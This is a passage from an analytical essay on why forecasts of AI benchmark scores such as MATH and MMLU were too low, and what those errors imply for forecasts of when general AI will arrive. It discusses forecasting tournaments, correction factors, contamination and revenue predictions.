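The result was 67.5%, but forecasters had no reason to think from those two scores that it was more likely than 53% or 90%. MATH had only its launch score, so the only trend they could use was how scores changed with model size, which Hendrycks and colleagues had extrapolated far beyond the models they tested.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tests how far such trends can be extrapolated by using models trained with less compute to predict the performance of one trained with more. For the models and test it examined, forecasts were useful if the smaller models used at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. When they all used less, the errors grew and the fitted curve became unreliable.

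### Jumps and combined improvements

Benchmark records stay flat for months and then jump when a laboratory releases a better model. Someone using Steinhardt's list in September 2021 would have counted three leading models in the previous 33 months. If releases are random at that average rate, the chance of none in the next nine months is

$$e^{-9 \times 3/33} \approx 0.44.$$

There was a 44% chance that the MMLU record would not rise, so a median only a few points above it was defensible. The upper end of the forecast was too low, because it did not leave enough room for one large jump or several. Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM all came out within those nine months. At the earlier rate, the chance of three or more such models was about 5%. Either the forecasters were unlucky or the field had sped up, but three models are too few to tell which.

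Jumps in the record can make forecasts too low on average even if every median is correct, but they probably don't fully explain these errors. Suppose the record has a 40% chance of rising by 20 points each year and otherwise stays the same. The correct median forecast is no change, which will be exactly right in most years and 20 points too low in the others, or 8 points too low on average. Results should exceed a correct median no more than half the time, though, and in the table the MATH and MMLU results exceeded every median but one.

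One system can also combine several improvements. Minerva used mathematical training, written working and majority voting, and a forecaster who considered only one of these would have expected a much smaller gain. Overlooking an improvement always lowers a forecast. If five possible improvements each have a 40% chance of adding 5 points, the expected gain is 10 points. A forecaster who thinks of only three expects 6 points.

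Forecasters can also overlook setbacks, as Steinhardt did when he assumed that the next model to set a record would have at least as much mathematical training as Minerva. His list of possible gains seems to have removed most of the pessimism, since his median for MATH was slightly too high. Even with a list, it is hard to judge how many improvements will coincide. In *AI Forecasting: Two Years In*, he points out that the 2023 MATH record required both the release of GPT-4 and someone to train it further on mathematics problems. He didn't think it was obvious, even in hindsight, that both would happen in time.

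### The best of many attempts

A record is the best result from all the laboratories, so it should be higher than a typical new model's score. If new models' MMLU scores follow a bell curve centred on 57% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of three will average about 61% and the best of ten about 65%. A forecaster who used a typical model's score to predict the record would be 4 to 8 points too low.

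Steinhardt's list has three new models, so this mistake could explain at most about 4 points of Hypermind's 10-point miss on MMLU. It is also an odd mistake when the question asks for the highest score. Trend lines mostly avoid it because past records are also the best of many attempts. For the same reason, when *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) extrapolates from dates, it fits its curves only to models that no earlier model had beaten. When it extrapolates from computing power, it fits them only to models that no model using less computing power had beaten.

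Growth in the number of competing laboratories is probably not the main reason the early forecasts were too low. That number has grown since 2021, so the forecasts should have become steadily worse, but some crowds in 2025 overestimated progress on Humanity's Last Exam.

Official records can also be lower than the scores the best systems could reach. Steinhardt noted in 2023 that several known techniques would probably raise MMLU scores, but nobody had formally reported results with them. A forecaster who correctly judged what was possible could still have predicted too high a score.

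### Expecting little change

Many questions about politics and war ask whether something unusual will happen soon, and it usually doesn't. Forecasters who do well on these questions have learned to predict little change. That habit tends to make their forecasts too low for a benchmark whose top score rises ten or twenty points a year.

In 2017, Grace and colleagues cited a long-term study in which experts predicted political outcomes less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. They thought AI experts had some advantages over political experts. Individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been "impressively regular", and forecasters can use that regularity.

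The XPT's forecasts of spending on AI training fit the status-quo explanation well. According to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, the superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI's estimates ranged from 34% to 91%. Over eight years, spending would grow 2.3-fold at 11% a year and about 10-fold at 34%. The superforecasters also put current spending at $35 million, compared with Epoch AI's $60 million, so some of them may also have started from old information.

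But the XPT's experts, who included experts on other risks because few AI specialists answered, were hardly bolder. They got the current figure right but expected it to grow only 5.7% to 19.5% a year. Both groups forecast that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost around $100 million to $180 million. Ajeya Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence in 2023, thought the cost would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. A reader of the tournament's report found that the experts had started much higher than the superforecasters and lowered their forecasts after discussion. If the habit affected these forecasts, discussion seems to have spread it to the experts.

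This explanation doesn't fit Steinhardt or the creators of MATH. They were machine-learning researchers who had no record in geopolitics to protect, and in 2021 they expected even less progress on MATH than Hypermind's crowd did. Not all superforecasters expect little change now, either. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the top quarter of superforecasters on its current panel expect AI to score at least 60% on the hard level of LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030.

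### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

If forecasters generally underestimate AI progress, they should do so outside exam scores too. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, looked for this bias in 111 questions that Open Philanthropy had commissioned from Metaculus, with prizes for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers.

Taking all 69 together, Prieto found no bias. The outcome percentiles were spread about as evenly as they would be for a calibrated forecaster. The picture changed when he separated the questions by subject:

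- On benchmarks, the crowd expected too little progress.
- On computing power, such as the total capacity of the world's leading supercomputers, it expected too much.
- On the number of new research papers in particular areas of machine learning, it also expected too much.
- On economic measures, such as technology companies' market value, it was slightly too high, but this could easily be chance.

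Forecasters may therefore have underestimated benchmark scores in particular, not AI progress in general. Prieto has doubts about this reading because the leading supercomputers mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI, and the number of papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. He also cautions that nobody else had thoroughly checked his results, and that most of the questions came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after. The economic pattern had reversed by 2025, when AI Digest's respondents underestimated revenue by almost half. But they overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

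Two earlier sets of forecasts also suggest that forecasters were not generally pessimistic about AI progress. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions found weak, inconclusive evidence that Metaculus forecasters had expected too much progress. Prieto found no bias in either direction in a smaller Metaculus series from 2019 and 2020, whose forecasters included AI safety experts.

His results show overconfidence much more clearly. When a result fell below the crowd's median forecast, it was more often below the crowd's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. For a calibrated forecaster, only one in five results below the median would be that low. This error can come from ranges that are too narrow, but not from pessimism.

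The crowd's log scores were also poor, averaging 0.70 compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. Spreading probability evenly over the possible answers earns zero, and about 70% of the forecasts did better than that. The 70% figure is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems, because even someone who knew the exact odds for the total of two dice would beat an even spread only two times in three.

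Prieto found no sign that accuracy depended on the time between a question's closing and its result, although old information should reduce accuracy more when that gap is longer. Having more forecasters didn't improve accuracy either, but every question had at least 25, which may already be enough.

### Which benchmarks people choose to forecast

Researchers design new tests to be hard for current systems, and contest organisers pick tests with room for improvement. The record score on a test can't fall, and a record of 6.9% can rise by 90 points. Large forecasting errors on such a test are therefore almost bound to be underestimates, even if forecasters aren't generally pessimistic about progress.

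On an S-curve, a low starting score makes early progress look slow. The same gain in log-odds that takes a system from 7% to 17% will take it from 50% to 73%. People who extrapolate from the first few results will underestimate progress until the score reaches the middle of the scale, and overestimate it near the top.

Forecasters could see how much room for improvement MATH had, so the choice of tests with low scores doesn't excuse their forecasts. Steinhardt also chose his benchmarks before seeing the results. His contest had four, and progress on one of them, the robustness test, was slower than forecast. The two large misses were both on language tests, but with only two tests of each kind, this is at most weak evidence that forecasters underestimated language progress in particular.

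Selection bias is a bigger problem for anyone drawing general lessons. Laboratories report results on tests where they expect to do well, and people remember the tests on which scores rose quickly. When scores on a test stay at 10% for years, it attracts few new attempts and even fewer articles. The history of famous benchmarks therefore exaggerates how fast scores rise on a typical new test, and a forecaster who relied on it would tend to predict scores that are too high.

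### Which explanations fit

A shortage of data explains the low forecasts from 2021 much better than those from 2022. By the final stage of the XPT, participants knew about Minerva, and MMLU scores were already rising steeply, yet their forecasts for 2024 were still too low. The AI experts' errors on the benchmarks were small enough to be due to chance, so mainly the superforecasters' errors need another explanation.

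The most consistently supported explanation is that the forecasters' ranges were too narrow. Results fell too far above and below them. But wider ranges would not have raised the median forecasts.

Staying close to the status quo, anchoring on a displayed score and spending only a few minutes on a question all produce a median forecast not far above the current record. None of these contests hid the record from half the participants or paid half of them ten times as much, which could have helped distinguish between these explanations.

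These cases also can't show whether forecasters had a lasting bias or were forecasting during one unusually fast period of progress. The worst misses all concern results from 2022 and 2023, when a few related language models raised scores on many tests at once. The forecasts for 2025 were better, but they came from different people, who had already seen those jumps.

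## What the record implies for forecasts of general capability

People often use the early errors on exam benchmarks to argue that general AI will arrive sooner than experts expect. The argument has three steps:

1. Forecasters expected exam scores to rise more slowly than they did.
2. The same people, thinking in the same way, estimate when AI will match people at most kinds of work.
3. Their dates for general AI are therefore too late.

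The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when LEAP, the institute's standing panel, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, while superforecasters expect it in 2047.

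These experts don't think AGI is as likely as not by 2050. Allowing for the 80%, the chance by then is 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. (This is approximate, because it combines medians from separate questions.)

Some forecasters expect important milestones much sooner. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this milestone as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Such a system could still fall far short of LEAP's definition of AGI, so his forecast and LEAP's could both turn out to be right.

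### Whether the errors carry over

Forecasts for language exams in 2021 and 2022 were too low. This is less true of the 2025 benchmarks, where some forecasts were too high. The blog post *2025 in AI predictions* collected public predictions about 2025, most of which overestimated AI's advances. But it used a convenience sample, and bold predictions are easier to find than cautious ones.

People who forecast AGI dates today have had years to learn from the early errors. After ChatGPT's release, AI Impacts' respondents moved their date for high-level machine intelligence 13 years earlier. Adjusting a 2026 forecast for an error made in 2021 may therefore count the same evidence twice.

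Some evidence suggests that LEAP's experts are still too cautious. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has already beaten their 2026 forecast for the hard level of LiveCodeBench Pro, and its score of 33% equals their median forecast for the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. But according to a reader's comment there, GPT-5.2 solved only five of 15 problems. That is two more than earlier models had solved together.

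Another sign comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It measures a system's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need to do the software tasks that the system can complete at a given success rate. When the 2026 LEAP survey opened in April, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

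The same experts gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolates a doubling every 170 days, which would take the horizon from 3.1 to 8 hours by about the end of 2026. The trend may slow, but it would have to slow very sharply for the horizon to take until 2030 to reach eight hours.

Even if experts are underestimating benchmark scores, their forecast dates for AGI aren't necessarily too late. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031 at the time, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who expects it to take several decades. A crucial difference between them is how much they count benchmark progress as progress towards general machine intelligence, so two people could agree on every future exam score and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

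An AGI forecast combines an estimate of when AI will master the exams with an estimate of how long general capability will take after that. Suppose a forecaster in 2021 expected AI to master the exams in 2035 and to reach AGI 25 years later, in 2060. If AI masters the exams in 2025 and the forecaster keeps the 25-year gap, the AGI forecast moves to 2050. But the forecaster may notice that lawyers and doctors still do most of their old work, decide that the exams required less general ability than they seemed to, and lengthen the gap to 35 years, which moves the forecast back to 2060.

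### Why a correction factor doesn't work

Someone who accepts the argument anyway might use the error in a MATH forecast to estimate how much earlier AGI will come. In August 2021, Hypermind's crowd expected a score of 52% on MATH in June 2025, 46 months later. Minerva came within two points of that in under 11 months, so the expected wait was more than four times too long. LEAP's experts expect AGI in 24 years, and dividing that by the same factor gives a little over five years, or 2031.

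Other forecasts from the same contest give very different dates. The waits below are in months from 18 August 2021, when Steinhardt published the forecasts.

| Score the crowd expected | Expected wait | Actual wait | Factor | 2050 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 12.7% | 10.4 | 10.4 | 1.0 | 2050 |
| MATH, 21% | 22.4 | 10.4 | 2.2 | 2037 |
| MATH, 31% | 34.4 | 10.4 | 3.3 | 2033 |
| MATH, 52% | 46.4 | 10.4 (for 50.3%) | 4.5 | 2031 |
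| MMLU, 57.1% | 10.4 | Under 4 | About 2.8 | About 2035 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10, 70.4% | 10.4 | More than 10.4 | Below 1 | After 2050 |

Minerva was the first model to reach the forecast score in all four MATH rows, so the factor depends only on which forecast we pick. By this measure, the 12.7% forecast was exactly on time, even though it was 38 points too low.

Robustness to altered images improved more slowly than the crowd expected. If the record took twice as long as forecast to reach 70.4%, applying the same correction to the AGI forecast would move it to 2074.

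Robustness could be one of the last obstacles to general capability as LEAP defines it. The definition requires a system that professionals could rely on for nearly all their tasks, and a system that can be fooled by slight changes to its input might not qualify. This may be a reason not to prefer the language tests, even though they seem closer to general ability than recognising small photographs does.

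A correction factor calculated from waits of months may not apply to a wait of decades. Some of the surprising progress probably came from companies spending more on training than forecasters expected, and that spending can't keep multiplying for 24 years.

### How much a run of misses counts

A few language models caused most of the early misses, so the misses are weaker evidence of bias than the same number of unrelated errors would be. Suppose every pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ. Then *n* results tell us as much about the average error as

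$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent results. Nobody has measured ρ for these forecasts, but if it were 0.5, ten results would be worth 1.8 independent ones. Even a thousand results would be worth fewer than two.

Suppose 80% of results land above biased forecasters' medians and 50% land above unbiased forecasters' medians. Ten independent results above the median would favour bias by 1.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 110 to 1, while two would favour it by only about 2.6 to 1.

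GPT-4 improved on earlier models in law, mathematics and many other subjects at once, without a separate program for each. If a single line of models can keep improving across subjects, an early arrival of AGI is more plausible than it would be if every subject needed its own breakthrough.

### The case for earlier dates

In *What will GPT-2030 look like*, Steinhardt argues that people underestimate AI because they start from what current systems can do and add whatever improvements "feel reasonable", which is too little in a fast-moving field. He recommends measuring the past rate of progress, extending it, and then adjusting for likely slowdowns or speedups.

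In 2023, he used this method to forecast what a large language model would be like in 2030. He predicted that it would be superhuman at programming, hacking and mathematics, but worse than people at some things they find easy. He guessed that it could do the equivalent of several days of human work before someone had to reset or redirect it, and gave a 40% chance that a general-purpose model could assemble a scale-model Ferrari by itself. He estimated each ability separately, so rapid progress on one exam didn't raise all his forecasts.

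In 2023, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper argued on Planned Obsolescence that many experts would "soon be surprised yet again", because they had underestimated training spending, which would bring another jump in ability. Cotra and Piper also quote the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had expected anything like a human mind to take hundreds of years and said the accelerating progress had caught him completely off guard.

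Cotra also moved her own AGI date earlier, from a forecast centred on the 2050s in her influential "biological anchors" report of the early 2020s to an estimate of 2040 by 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says the original date is no longer plausible, even though most of the report's disputed assumptions held up. This supports earlier dates, but it also shows that a forecaster can be right about many of the causes of progress and still give a date that looks decades too late.

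Recent surprises have moved forecasts both later and earlier. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* roughly halved its probability that AI research would be fully automated within three years. A few months later, Kokotajlo moved his date for an automated coder more than a year earlier. If forecasters were still making the mistake they made in 2021, we would expect nearly all their revisions to go in the same direction.

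Results fell outside forecasters' ranges too often, so the record supports wider ranges better than it supports any particular earlier date for AGI. Even if the median stays at 2050, wider ranges put more probability on AGI in the next few years and on dates after 2065.

### Exam scores and useful work

Some critics think exam scores exaggerate what AI can do. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) argues that models can reach the top of a fixed benchmark "through scale and memorization" and that newer models still have surprising blind spots.

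Memorisation is possible when test questions leak into the training data, which researchers call contamination. Suppose a share *c* of the questions leaked and the model gets all of those right. If it would answer a share *s* of unseen questions correctly, its score is

$$c + (1-c)s.$$

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU. Assuming it answered every leaked question correctly, its score on the rest would be about 85% if a tenth of the questions had leaked and 81% if three-tenths had. About half the test would have to have leaked for that score to fall to the 72.5% that Hypermind's crowd forecast. Steinhardt thinks that some contamination of GPT-4's score is likely, but that the model probably still has a wider range of knowledge than any living person.

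Contamination can't explain good results on new questions. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems every year, and in July 2026 several AI systems got perfect scores of 42 out of 42, as Cotra reports on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

Format is a more serious problem. Exam questions are short and self-contained, and usually have an answer that someone can check, while much real work has none of these features. Epoch AI makes a similar point about the machine-learning tasks in RE-Bench, which have quick feedback and little parallel work, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. A system could do very well on RE-Bench without being able to automate AI research.

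Easy checking can have a large effect. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes AI systems completing easy-to-verify software projects that would take people months or years. Its tentative estimate of the 50% time horizon on such tasks in March 2026 was at least a month. In January, the longest horizon on METR's tasks had been 4 hours and 49 minutes. Newer models explain some of that gap, but probably not most of it.

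Companies can also train for a particular test. Epoch AI says that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. Their work may make models better at fixing bugs without necessarily making them better at deciding what software to build.

### Revenue and Cotra's predictions

In 2025, respondents to AI Digest's survey underestimated the leading AI companies' revenue by almost half. If exams exaggerated AI's usefulness, we might instead expect forecasters to overestimate what customers would pay for it.

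Cotra took the survey on 13 December 2024 and later scored her answers on Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she forecast about a week before OpenAI announced o3. But she underestimated revenue, predicting $17 billion when the result was $30.5 billion. The survey's outdated starting figure explains only part of that error, since applying her growth rate to the later estimate of that figure gives $24 billion, still about a fifth too low.

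Revenue is a useful check because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test questions. But it can grow just because more companies adopt existing systems, so forecasters who underestimated it could have misjudged adoption rather than capability. Revenue is also far from a measure of AGI as LEAP defines it.

In January 2026, Cotra predicted what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five areas, she chose an easier task that she thought had about an 80% chance and a harder one with about 20%. This was the position on 13 August, according to her:

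| Area | Easier task | Status | Harder task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not done |
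| Game design | Make a simple story game lasting two hours | Probably done | Make a story game as good as her favourites | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Disputed |

AI systems had solved more than a dozen open mathematical questions, but several people told Cotra that the systems couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper themselves. She relied heavily on two AI models to help with the scoring, and they gave different answers on whether AI could organise the party.

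Cotra judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The number of completed tasks doesn't clearly show this. If each task had a constant chance of being done each day, her probabilities implied 3.7 completed tasks by mid-August, and she counted three or four. Her judgement makes more sense for software and for mathematics, where AI completed or nearly completed both tasks early. Her median forecast for METR's 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and by March she called her software forecasts "much too conservative" in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026).

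In January, she had also given a 10% chance of nearly full automation of AI research by the end of the year. In August, she declined to automatically raise her probabilities for such extreme milestones. She had chosen the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes tasks easier for AI. The same reasoning applies to exams, which are even easier to specify than a task like organizing a children's party.

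### Short-run accuracy and long-run dates

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants' accuracy on short-run questions was unrelated to their views on long-run risk. If the same is true of predictions of when AGI will arrive, a forecaster's accuracy on MMLU is a poor reason to adopt their AGI prediction.

However, the accuracy scores covered 38 questions on topics from bioweapons to hydrogen prices, and only a handful were about AI. That is too few to show whether people who are good at forecasting AI in particular give better AGI dates. Risk is also a separate question from timing, since someone can expect AGI soon and think it will be safe.

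For a more direct test, the tournament had participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. If it happens, the experts will clearly win, with a log score of −2.4 against the superforecasters' −4.6. If it doesn't, the superforecasters will lead only slightly, with −0.01 against −0.09, so the disagreement about later dates will remain mostly open.

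Finding the best forecasters would also remove only some of the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half the variation in LEAP forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

### Making better forecasts

Forecasters can allow for another surprise without dividing every date by four. Suppose a forecaster shares the LEAP experts' view that AGI, if it comes this century, has a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050, and gives it 6% by 2031. She thinks there is one chance in ten that the largest MATH correction is right, which would make the chance by 2031 about 50%. Her new probability for 2031 is

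$$0.9 \times 6\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 10.4\%.$$

The probability she gives to a very early date almost doubles, but her median moves by only two or three years. If she takes the robustness result seriously, she should also add some probability to late dates.

Converting percentage scores to log-odds makes the pace of progress implied by a forecast easier to see. The LEAP experts' forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030, imply a rise of about 0.28 a year in log-odds. The MMLU record rose by 0.59 a year between 2020 and 2022. The experts may have had good reasons to expect about half that pace on a different test.

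Revenue has no upper limit, so growth multiples work better for measuring it. Cotra's median forecast for December 2026 was $110 billion, which she described as roughly a fivefold increase. But $110 billion is only 3.6 times the starting figure of $30.5 billion, and fivefold growth would give about $150 billion. Her range was wider on the high side, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion.

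Forecasters should also write down their reasons. When Cotra reviewed her 2025 revenue forecast, she first thought she had confused annualised revenue with the year's total, then concluded that she must have multiplied the starting figure by a growth rate. She would not have had to guess if she had written down her reasoning in 2024. Epoch AI had the same difficulty with the other respondents, because only 33 of the revenue forecasts came with reasons, and 22 of those were too vague to show which kind of revenue the person meant. For AGI dates, the most useful thing to record is how far a given benchmark score would move the date, since people like Lifland and Erdil disagree about this.

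Forecasts of AI's effect on work need to be made and scored separately from forecasts of benchmark results. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* before METR reported a study in which AI tools made people less productive. The group later said on its blog that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up work in early 2025. Rising benchmark scores would not have revealed that error, but forecasters could have found it sooner by predicting, and then measuring, how long people take to finish the same kind of job with and without AI.
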